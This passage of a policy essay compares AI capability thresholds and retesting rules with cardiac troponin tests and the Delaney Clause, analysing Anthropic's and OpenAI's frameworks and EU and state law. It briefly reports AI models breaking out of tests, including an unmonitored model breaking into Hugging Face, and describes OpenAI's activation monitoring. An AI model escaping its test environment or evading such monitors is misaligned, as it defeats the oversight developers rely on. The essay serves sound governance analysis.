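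Across all patients, the reduction was 3% and could have been due to chance. This is consistent with the larger effect among reclassified patients, because they accounted for only about 8% of the heart attacks and deaths. An 18% reduction among them would lower the total by about 1.4%, too little for even this trial to detect reliably.

The improvement was greatest in patients with heart damage that wasn't caused by a restricted blood supply, especially when the cause was another heart condition. The researchers had expected the benefit to go to people whose heart attacks the old test had missed. Lee and colleagues suggest that longer stays gave doctors time to find and treat the other heart conditions, but the trial didn't record most of the relevant care.

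This was an observational analysis of the trial, so general improvements in care could have contributed to the fall in deaths, although the result was similar when the researchers looked only at the period when some hospitals used one test and some used the other. Deaths among reclassified patients fell by about 10 percentage points before adjustment, but only about 2.5 points of this came from cardiovascular deaths, even though a heart test would more plausibly prevent deaths from heart disease than from other causes. Official records may have misclassified some deaths, or the two groups may have differed in ways that the adjustment didn't remove.

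Anyone judging the new test after one year would have seen no benefit, even though it led to many new prescriptions straight away. Similarly, adding a safeguard to a reclassified AI model doesn't show that the stricter tier has reduced harm. A safeguard designed for the models already in that tier may also not suit the new one. For example, if a better test reveals that a model can help attackers who steal its weights, stronger monitoring of ordinary users won't address that danger.

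### Separating the measurement from the diagnosis

As troponin blood tests became more sensitive, a raised result became weaker evidence of a heart attack, because many other conditions also damage the heart. *Non-ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (2026) describes how doctors increasingly had to assess hospital patients who had raised troponin but no other sign of a heart attack. Cardiologists responded by distinguishing heart-muscle injury, which the test detects, from a heart attack, which they diagnose only with further evidence, such as symptoms or electrocardiogram changes.

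The latest international definition, *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* by Mills, Newby and colleagues, takes this further. It still defines injury by separate 99th-percentile limits for men and women. But when another acute illness has strained the heart, doctors now need evidence of narrowed coronary arteries or new damage on a scan before they diagnose a heart attack. After a heart procedure, the diagnosis no longer depends on troponin exceeding a fixed multiple of the limit. Both changes aim for greater specificity. For heart attacks that begin in the coronary arteries themselves, the definition puts sensitivity first, to avoid missing anyone. Mills also co-authored the Scottish trial.

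Cardiologists therefore kept using the sensitive test but did not diagnose from it alone. OpenAI's two-stage process is similar, since a high score on an automated test can lead to closer examination before anyone chooses the model's tier.

Some researchers would replace the single cutoff with a probability. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* (2026) describes a program called CoDE-ACS that estimates the probability of a classic heart attack from troponin, age, sex, other illnesses and the time since symptoms began. It classified 61% of patients as low-probability, compared with 27% using fixed troponin thresholds, and 99.6% of its low-probability classifications were correct. Its developers could test it on more than 10,000 patients whose diagnoses were known, but no AI developer has nearly that many models whose level of danger is known.

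### The Delaney Clause and the meaning of zero

In food regulation, the threshold itself could move. The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to American food law in 1958, bars regulators from treating any additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose or the risk. Congress extended the rule to colour additives in 1960 and kept a version of it for animal drugs in 1968.

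Better chemical analysis matters for substances that might leave a residue in food, but it makes little difference for ingredients a company adds deliberately, because the company already knows how much it is using. Farmers gave animals drugs such as diethylstilbestrol (DES), a hormone that causes cancer but passes quickly out of the body. In 1962 Congress allowed carcinogens in animal feed if government-approved methods found "no residue" in the meat, milk or eggs, so what counted as no residue depended on how sensitive those methods were.

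Suppose an old method can detect residues down to 100 parts per billion, a new one can detect them down to 1, and scientists consider the risk insignificant below 50.

| Residue in the meat | "No residue", old method | "No residue", new method | Fixed limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 parts per billion | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| 80 parts per billion | Allowed | Banned | Banned |

Under the "no residue" rule, both kinds of meat are banned once inspectors switch to the new method, even though neither the law nor the risk has changed. Under a fixed limit, inspectors reach the same result with any method that is sensitive enough. The old method isn't, because it would miss the residue of 80.

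Politicians anticipated this problem. *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), a legal opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, recounts the debate. In 1960 the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, assured manufacturers that his department would not pursue ever more sensitive methods without a scientific reason. Representative Leonor Sullivan worried instead about harm that people had already suffered, and she expected better tests to reveal more of it. The government had once spent $10 million removing hormone-treated chickens from the market after finding residues in their skin.

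The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once held that it should generally adopt the best available detection method. It later defined "no residue" as a concentration that posed no significant cancer risk, taking into account how much of each food people ate. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted part of this approach. The FDA could reject a method too insensitive to detect a significant risk, and didn't have to adopt a more sensitive one merely because it existed. But if an approved method did find a residue, the agency could not call it "no residue", however small the risk.

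This gave the FDA an incentive not to approve more sensitive methods. It could keep a harmless trace legal by declining to approve a method that would detect it, but not by measuring the trace and explaining why it was harmless. If an AI developer's framework moved a model into a stricter tier after any success under the best available elicitation, the developer would have a similar incentive to stop improving its elicitation, since that would be the easiest way to keep the model in its tier.

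### How courts and Congress responded

Courts refused to soften the rule. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the clause for colour additives had no exception for trivial risks. Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly* (1992) summarises a second case, about pesticides, which counted as additives in processed food if they were more concentrated there than the law allowed in the raw crop. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had permitted four pesticides when there was no evidence that they caused cancer. In 1988 it found that they did, but it kept the permissions because it considered the risk negligible, and the court did not accept that exception.

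The court ruled against the EPA, and the Supreme Court let the decision stand in 1993. An EPA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times, in *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*, that the agency had little choice but to begin revoking the permissions. *Modernize the Food Safety Laws*, by ACSH, an advocacy group that wanted to abolish the clause, says regulators had mostly avoided enforcing it to the letter until then. The group argued that because modern methods could detect minute traces, zero tolerance now ruled out even those.

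Congress, unlike the courts, could make exceptions. In 1977 it barred the government for 18 months from restricting the sweetener saccharin, and required labels and further studies instead. In 1996 it removed all pesticide residues from the legal definition of a food additive, so the Delaney Clause no longer applied to them. The House approved the change 417 to 0.

*Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Turner, 1998) shows that the clause still covered food and colour additives and animal drugs, although many newspapers had reported that Congress had repealed it. For pesticides, Congress replaced the clause with a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", which a report on the bill interpreted as no more than one extra case of cancer per million people over a lifetime. Congress also added a tenfold safety margin for infants and children.

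The new standard applied to both raw and processed food. *New Uniform Standards for Pesticide Residues in Food* (Mintzer and Osteen, 1997) explains that before 1996, regulators setting limits for raw crops also had to consider the need for an economical food supply. The change therefore tightened the rule for raw crops while loosening the one for processed food, which helps explain why both industry and consumer groups supported it. Some campaigners still objected that 35 pesticides close to a ban would stay in use.

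A risk limit doesn't become stricter just because chemists can detect smaller amounts. But regulators have to estimate the risk, and Turner asks whether anyone can accurately measure a one-in-a-million risk, or the combined effect of several residues. Flemming defended the original ban in 1960 because nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen. He promised to ask Congress for permission to set limits once science provided a sound basis for them. For pesticides in processed food, Congress didn't replace the ban with a risk standard until 1996.

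The original rule still applies elsewhere. *Food Additive Reform*, published by the Food and Drug Law Institute about 60 years after the clause became law, describes how the FDA had to act against several artificial flavourings because they had caused cancer in rodents at extremely high doses, even though the agency had calculated that they posed no risk to public health. The law gave the FDA no way to use this better estimate of the risk.

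### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Scottish trial was feasible because heart attacks are common. Even so, its designers estimated only a 74–85% chance of detecting the benefit they hoped for. Suppose a dangerous AI model has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year, and stricter safeguards halve that chance. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 4,700 models in each group for a year. Leading developers release a few dozen models a year at most, and the trial would require letting catastrophes happen, which nobody would accept.

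Researchers can count lesser harms, such as ordinary fraud or blocked attacks, but safeguards may not affect these the way they affect rare disasters. They can also count refusals and detected jailbreaks. These counts resemble the number of prescriptions in the Scottish trial, which doubled without a clear benefit in the first year.

Food regulators also lack visible outcomes to work from. An added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million means 250 extra cases among 250 million people, spread over several decades, and nobody could distinguish these from ordinary cancers. Regulators therefore rely on animal tests and exposure estimates. AI developers also have to rely on proxy tests, so food regulation is a closer comparison than cardiology in this respect.

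Unlike diseases and chemicals, attackers respond to what the developer does. If a developer restricts one model, they may look for a way round the new safeguards or switch to another company's model, in which case incidents involving the restricted model would fall while the total stayed the same. Counting incidents across all models would help, as counting patients across all stages does with stage migration, but companies would have to share information about misuse.

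AI evaluations also differ in what a more sensitive test finds. A better chemical method finds smaller residues, and the new troponin thresholds added patients with less heart damage on average. A better capability evaluation can find an ability that is just as dangerous but takes more effort to draw out, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to break into AISI's Zero Energy network. Once somebody has found an effective method, others may be able to copy it with little effort. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a model is less dangerous because it crosses a threshold only under a more thorough test.

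Patients also bear both the risks of a heart attack and the burdens of treatment, so their doctors can weigh one against the other. With AI, the developer and its users bear most of the burden of extra safeguards, while the victims of an attack may never have used the model. Food law deals with a similar conflict by requiring the company that wants to sell an additive to prove that it is safe, not just point out that nobody has yet shown any harm.

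## Should thresholds change when the tests improve?

Regulators and food companies had to follow the Delaney Clause until Congress changed it, but AI developers set their own thresholds and can revise them when they choose. Anthropic changed its scaling policy four times between April and July 2026. A developer whose model crosses a threshold only under a new test can therefore move the model into a stricter tier, change the threshold, or give thresholds less weight in its decisions.

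### One model, five responses

The model from the earlier example scored 52 on the old test and 64 on the new one. The stricter tier begins at 60. Attackers can currently get the model to perform at 55, and its underlying capability is 70, which the developer doesn't know.

| Response | What happens to this model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the threshold | Moves to the stricter tier | The developer may have chosen 60 with the old test in mind |
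| Rescore older models and recalibrate | Stays in the lower tier if the new line is above 64 | Carries over the old test's mistakes |
| Add a warning level at 50 | Triggered the warning at 52, and now moves to the stricter tier | Also flags models that would never reach 60 |
| Add a middle tier from 50 to 60 | Moves from the middle tier to the stricter one | More lines for a change of test to push models across |
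| Replace the line with a written risk assessment | Depends on the argument | Outsiders find it hard to check |

Keeping the threshold is clearly right if it describes an ability in words and experts have now watched the model use that ability. But the developer then has to hold its other models to the same line. Suppose three older models are still in use, and the developer runs the new test on them as well:

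| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Older model A | 40 | 48 |
| Older model B | 45 | 55 |
| Older model C | 50 | 62 |
| The model in question | 52 | 64 |

If the threshold stays at 60, model C must move too. The scores also show that the newest model isn't unusual. Among the older models, each extra point on the old test corresponds to 1.4 more points on the new one, so a model that scored 52 on the old test should score about 65 on the new one.

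Recalibration uses the same figures to convert the threshold from 60 on the old test to 76 on the new one, so the model stays in the lower tier. The earlier estimate of 72 assumed that each test misses the same amount of capability in every model, which is inconsistent with these scores. No model has come near 76, so that figure is a projection. It is also higher than the model's underlying capability of 70, so the model could never cross the new threshold, however well anyone elicited its capabilities. To choose between 60 and 76, the developer needs evidence from outside both tests, such as what experts can get a model that scores 64 to do against a well-defended system.

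A middle tier would make the step smaller. The model would already have been in it under the old test, perhaps with closer monitoring but without the most expensive security. However, the new test raised these four scores by 8 to 12 points, and if tiers are only 10 points wide, such an increase will move most models into another tier.

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for automated research into two, one for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and another for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. Its policy has had only one such threshold since February 2026, although Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows for earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder safeguards. OpenAI's removal of its two unused lower levels suggests that a middle tier is worth having only if it requires something that the lower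 tier doesn't.

The remaining option is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Before the new test, the developer might have argued that this model couldn't carry out the attack. The new test undermines that claim, so the developer must now argue that attackers can't draw out the ability or that its safeguards would stop them. It could point out that attackers only reach 55, but it would have to explain how it will notice when they reach 60. A safety case can therefore account for the difference between measured and accessible capability, which a threshold of 60 doesn't.

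The drawback is that the developer is writing an argument about its own product. METR's criticism of the February risk report shows that a company can publish an argument that doesn't support its conclusion, but also that review can help. The second version of METR's review accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report.

### How wide should a safety margin be?

Google DeepMind gives each of its "early warning evaluations" an alert threshold. A model that passes it may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests, so the company examines how close the model is to that level, analyses the risk and prepares a response. It can adjust the alert threshold, or test more often, if models are improving faster than it expected. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached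 the capability level, but sped up its work on safeguards.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a numerical margin in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. Tripling both, for example, increases effective compute ninefold. Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level, and it retested after every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly missed triggering the warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level.

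A new elicitation technique could use up that margin. Most of the techniques Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. If a model's training compute grew fourfold and somebody then found a technique equivalent to another fivefold increase, the combined effect would equal a 20-fold increase, well above the sixfold margin. Anthropic's rules also set aside 1% of compute for elicitation, but its testers could not try techniques that nobody had invented yet.

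In October 2024 Anthropic dropped both the sixfold margin and the 1% rule. It said that new research could make such specific methods outdated, and that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine the right margin. Instead, it would match the effort it expected from attackers, estimate informally how further progress would affect the results, and make a positive case that each model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold. This approach is more adaptable, but harder for outsiders to check than a sixfold margin.

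A developer can calculate a margin from the two things it has to cover. Let $T$ be the threshold, $g$ the most that the test might plausibly miss, and $d$ the most that the model might improve before the next test. The warning level should then be no higher than

$$W = T - g - d.$$

Suppose the old test in the example understates a model's capability by 5 to 25 points, the new one understates it by 3 to 9, and a model might gain 5 points before it is next tested. The warning level is then 30 on the old test and 46 on the new one. A model with an underlying capability of 45, which is not close to the threshold, would score between 20 and 40 on the old test, so it may well set off the warning. On the new test it would score between 36 and 42, which is too low to set off the warning.

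A better test therefore allows a narrower margin and causes fewer false alarms, which gives the developer a reason to improve its tests. Under the Delaney Clause, by contrast, a better method could only put more food in violation. But the developer has to estimate $g$, and it can't learn from its own test scores what the tests missed.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The original policy consisted of if-then commitments that required stricter safeguards once a model crossed a threshold. The company also hoped that a crossing would give it evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act.

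In practice, Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as the main example. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

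Anthropic's two other reasons have little to do with measurement. Governments had become more interested in competition and growth than in AI safety, and some safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research organisation, had said that its strictest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the world's most capable attackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its upper tiers to make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

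Under the new policy, Anthropic's own plans are mostly public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades its progress against them. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report. For each threat, Anthropic must explain in the report how much risk remains after safeguards and whether it believes it has crossed the relevant threshold. It must also explain why the benefits justify the risks overall.

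The policy still commits Anthropic to delaying development in some cases, all involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its relevant competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay until its protection is at least as good as theirs. In other situations, it promises only to consider a pause.

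Better tests would shrink the zone of ambiguity, but they wouldn't make the political climate less hostile or an unachievable security standard achievable. Anthropic could also have dealt with the ambiguity by keeping the fixed safeguards and lowering its thresholds to a point where its tests still gave clear negatives, though this would have restricted more models. The ambiguity is a good reason to stop expecting that crossing a threshold will convince everybody, but a weaker reason to make the safeguards less binding.

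### The research and weapons thresholds before and after

Anthropic's August risk report lists changes to two thresholds. The wording had changed considerably since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the version from February:

| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research: condition | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one | Models could replace the whole research staff at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate |
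| Automated research: baseline | Progress in 2018–2024 | The rate Anthropic would expect, and the fastest sustained rate it has observed, without significant help from AI |
| Automated research: cause and trend | Not specified | Automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration |
| Novel weapons: what the model must do | Significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | Replace scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team no longer needs one of a few hundred leading specialists |
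| Novel weapons: possible damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse |

The research threshold requires more growth than the word "doubling" suggests, because progress compounds. If effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, doubling the pace would mean two years' growth in one, which is about 81-fold rather than 18-fold.

In the July revision, Anthropic also specified that the threshold isn't met if AI only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI keeps it constant. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but this doesn't count. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of a dramatic process in which AI improves AI, and that it has found this difficult to define.

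Changing the baseline probably made the threshold harder to reach, since the fastest sustained pace is normally above the average. Suppose that progress between March 2024 and October 2025 was 1.5 times as fast as the average for 2018–2024. METR's November estimate of 1.9 times that pace would then be 2.85 times the older average, well past a doubling. The comparison isn't exact, because the February wording was about what one model could do, not how fast a whole company was progressing. But the new wording explicitly lets Anthropic act on what it expects, which makes the threshold easier to reach before the data are conclusive.

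The weapons threshold now covers less destructive weapons, but a model has to be able to replace an expert to meet it. Previously, significant help was enough. The time that Mythos 5.2 saved expert teams in the phage exercise may well count as significant help, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could replace a leading specialist, because the teams already had expertise.

In exchange, the new wording is easier to test against. It compares the model with the best AI available in 2023 and describes a well-resourced team as one with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top programmes. Anthropic said it changed the wording to more closely match the threat it was worried about.

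### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, eleven days after saying it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds the company first outlined in that framework.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new monitoring requirement that OpenAI announced at the same time. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute required, and OpenAI now uses it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because, according to Pachocki, the company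 had underestimated what the model could do.

The threshold for this requirement is a named model, Sol, rather than a score. If OpenAI changes its tests, it can compare Sol and a newer model on the new ones without converting old scores. But that doesn't show that Sol was the right threshold. If a weaker model could also break out of a test, it would do so unmonitored, as the model in July did.

OpenAI still used the existing definition of Critical when it designated Astra on 1 September. It does not appear to have published a new framework by early December.

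In November, OpenAI presented safety cases as a new part of its process. Pachocki also wants developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses a much stronger model, on how to evaluate such models and look for flaws in their safety cases. The Hugging Face incident shows why someone should look for flaws. If developers underestimate a model at the start of a safety case, they will conclude that it needs fewer safeguards than it does.

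### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI has also proposed thresholds that depend much less on elicitation. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by Pachocki, explains how the company has tracked its models by perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then the log-perplexity over a text of $N$ tokens is

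$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

and perplexity is $e^L$. Assuming natural logarithms, $e^{-L}$ is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
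| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to exceed it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, developed this idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main condition would be that people can still monitor the models.

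Perplexity doesn't reflect gains from reasoning because testers measure it by giving the model a finished text and recording the probability it assigns to each token. The model cannot write down intermediate steps, notice a mistake or try again. Training it to reason can make it far better at solving problems without making it any better at predicting that text.

Tools don't affect perplexity either, because the model doesn't use them when predicting a fixed text. In the *SWE-agent* experiment, better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score nearly sevenfold without changing the model's weights or perplexity.

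These omissions can be large. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same perplexity, although they are almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from reasoning and post-training. A limit based only on perplexity would have treated the two models alike. It would also keep the model in the worked example in the same tier after the new test, but it would ignore what the testers discovered.

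Pachocki also acknowledges that developers' figures are hard to compare because they train and evaluate on different data. He adds that nobody knows the lowest possible value, and that as models get close to it, small improvements may bring larger gains in ability. OpenAI measured its published figures on its own internal code, and the Greek outlet Infocom, citing TechCrunch, notes that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

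Another difficulty is that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity. OpenAI could derive its Critical threshold from a scenario of an attacker breaking into military systems, but no scenario leads to the number 0.70. Perplexity therefore seems better suited to deciding when to test a model than which tier it belongs in. A developer could run its full set of evaluations each time log-perplexity fell by a certain amount, as Anthropic once did for every fourfold increase in effective compute. It would still need to retest whenever someone found a better tool or a better way to make models reason.

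### When is a revised threshold a retreat?

A threshold restrains a developer because the developer sets it before knowing which model will reach it. If the developer can raise the threshold whenever a model gets close, that restraint disappears. Suppose the developer in the worked example raises the threshold from 60 to 70 after the new test, and from 70 to 80 when its next model scores 71. It may have a plausible reason each time, but no model enters the stricter tier.

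thezvi makes a related charge against Anthropic's February rewrite. In his view, Anthropic broke promises that other people had relied on, and so made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He gives the company credit for admitting in advance that it wasn't going to keep them, but thinks that a company should still pay a price for breaking its word, even if it had a strong reason.

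GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* defends the rewrite on balance, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. GovAI adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. A badly specified threshold may protect no one even if the company follows it. In the worked example, a developer that refused on principle to change either its old test or its threshold of 60 would have left the model in the lower tier after attackers had reached 62.

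Anthropic may have been right to drop a commitment it couldn't keep, and people may also be right to trust its next one less. GovAI's argument supports admitting that the old commitment was unrealistic, but it doesn't show that the new one is strong enough.

Timing is probably the best sign of whether a developer is recalibrating a threshold or retreating from it. A developer that revises a threshold before it knows the test results can't have chosen the new one to suit them. If it finds a problem with the threshold after seeing the results, it can judge the current model by the old wording and apply the new wording to later models, as OpenAI in effect did with Astra.

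Anthropic's revision of the research threshold is harder to judge. It took effect on 8 July, about a week before the data cut-off for the August risk report. Anthropic concluded from those data that the acceleration was less than twofold, and METR calculated 1.97 from the same data. (METR's figure of 1.9 comes from its separate investigation of newer models, published in November.) With a result so close to 2, the choice of baseline could decide whether Anthropic had met the threshold. In Anthropic's favour, Zinner reports that the company determined in November that it had met the threshold under the new wording, so the revision did not delay the crossing for long.

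Anthropic could have removed much of the doubt by publishing its result under both wordings. Readers could then see whether the revision had affected that decision and, if so, exactly what it had changed. This would suit the format of the risk reports, which, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, already contain a good deal that Anthropic didn't have to disclose.

The reason a company gives for a recalibration should also be a claim about the danger or the test, as when Anthropic decided in 2024 that a certain level of autonomy didn't call for stricter safeguards. Someone can check such a claim and show that it is wrong. Two of Anthropic's three reasons for the February rewrite concerned politics and what one company can achieve. Those reasons may justify changing a promise, but they aren't evidence that the models are less dangerous.

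A developer that is really correcting a threshold should also be willing to make it stricter. In the worked example, the developer may raise the line if it finds that 60 was too strict, but it should be equally prepared to lower it and move older models into the stricter tier. One change that keeps the newest model out of that tier proves little, but five in a row would be hard to explain as improvements in measurement. Keeping existing safeguards in place while the definition is in dispute is also reassuring. Anthropic did this in its rewrite, promising to maintain or improve its current protections against known biological and chemical weapons.

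It also matters who approves a change to the thresholds and when outsiders learn of it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose revisions. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences. Outsiders can compare the versions, but they may have no time to object before the new one applies. Developers would find it much harder to adjust a threshold for a model they were about to release if they announced each revision two months ahead and kept to the old threshold in the meantime.

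## Who must retest a model, and to what standard?

Revising a threshold affects a released model only if somebody retests it. The developer is usually responsible for retesting, and the European Union has the most detailed rules on when to do it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and limit systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework.

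These duties continue after release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes the European Commission's guidelines, which require developers to assess risk "continuously for each model throughout its entire lifecycle". The lifecycle begins with the main training run and includes any further training by the same developer.

### What should trigger a new assessment?

METR wrote its example as a template for developers, based mainly on the Code. In the template, a developer runs quick tests each time effective compute doubles and after each phase of further training. It also runs them before giving the model new tools, letting new teams use it, or relying on it for important internal work. It does a full assessment before release, and another whenever there is a material change in the model's capabilities, in how people can use it, or in the assumptions behind the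 decision that its risk was acceptable. It repeats the full assessment at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

The developer can skip the six-monthly assessment in some cases, for example if it will release a more capable model within a month. It can also skip the assessment if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed since its last report to the AI Office. A better test changes none of these, so a developer could conclude that it needn't retest a model just because testing has improved.

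The Code closes most of this gap with a separate rule on model reports, in which developers explain to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been materially undermined. The Code's examples of what could undermine it include further training, additional tools, more computing time per task, and material advances in evaluation methods. A developer may therefore have to reassess an unchanged model because of a new elicitation technique.

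Whether a developer must retest early when a new technique appears depends on how close the model's score was to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the technique typically adds about 12 points. A developer that justified its release with a score of 52 can no longer rely on that score, because the model would probably now score above 60. If the score was 30, the justification still holds, and the developer can wait for the next scheduled assessment.

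The Code calls for state-of-the-art elicitation but doesn't prescribe particular methods. This lets the standard rise as methods improve, but two developers can both claim to meet it after very different amounts of work. The Code also calls for safety margins that allow for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. These correspond to $g$ and $d$ in the earlier formula for a warning level, $W = T - g - d$, but developers decide how large to make them.

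*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at the University of Oxford, also recommends classifying a system repeatedly, from before its main training run until after its release. Before training, a developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do, so the first classification has to be provisional.

A developer knows when it has retrained a model or given it a new tool, but it may not notice when an outsider publishes better agent software. METR's template therefore includes monitoring a model's capabilities and effects after release. A developer could do this inexpensively by keeping a small, fixed set of difficult tasks and running the released model on them whenever a promising public tool appears. A clear jump in the score would then justify a full assessment.

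### The EU's compute line

Under the AI Act, whether a model faces these duties depends partly on how much computation was used to train it. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that create systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Developers can estimate this figure before training, and better prompting does not change it.

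The compute line therefore doesn't measure what elicitation can reveal. Suppose a developer trains a model with $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations and then fine-tunes it with another 1%. The total is $9.09 \times 10^{24}$, still below the line, even if the fine-tuning and better tools have taken the model from failing most hacking tasks to solving them. Conversely, an inefficiently trained model can cross the line without being especially dangerous. Crossing the line requires the developer to assess the model and limit its risks, but it doesn't place the model in a particular safety tier.

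A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, but can contest the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In deciding, the Commission can consider benchmark results, the tools the model can use and the number of users. A developer whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed reasons. A more sensitive test could therefore help bring a smaller model under the rules, and a convincing negative result could help remove another from them.

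### What the states require

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to write and publish their own safety frameworks, explaining how they set and assess capability thresholds, use outside evaluators, and decide when to update the framework. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new or substantially modified model. The law doesn't require an independent audit, nor does it require developers to retest an unmodified model when evaluation methods improve.

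A developer can still take on a duty to retest by promising to do so. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though the law is unclear on what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to promise little, because a promise to retest "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to retest every six months. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "as appropriate" for important actions.

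Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its scaling policy. thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, called it a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models used internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. If courts can enforce only the compliance framework, a promise to retest that appears only in the scaling policy remains voluntary.

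New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports may prompt a retest, but only after an incident has occurred.

Amodei now wants a law that goes considerably further. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test models, and regulators could block training or release if they considered the risk unacceptable. This would settle who must test, but regulators would still need to specify how hard the testers have to try. thezvi adds that a draft bill leaked from Anthropic would override a significant part of state law, so its protections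 would have to be compared with what the states would lose.

### Hosted models and released weights

A retest is only useful if the developer can act on the result. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can add filters, limit dangerous functions to vetted users, or withdraw the model. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers. These measures can limit further harm, but they don't undo harm that has already happened.

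Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall them. The developer can remove the download page and change the licence, but people who have copied the weights can keep running the model and can train it further to remove its refusals. Moving such a model into a stricter tier serves as a warning but doesn't put the tier's safeguards in place. The remaining remedies lie outside the model, such as software companies fixing the flaws it is good at finding and suppliers screening orders for dangerous biological materials.

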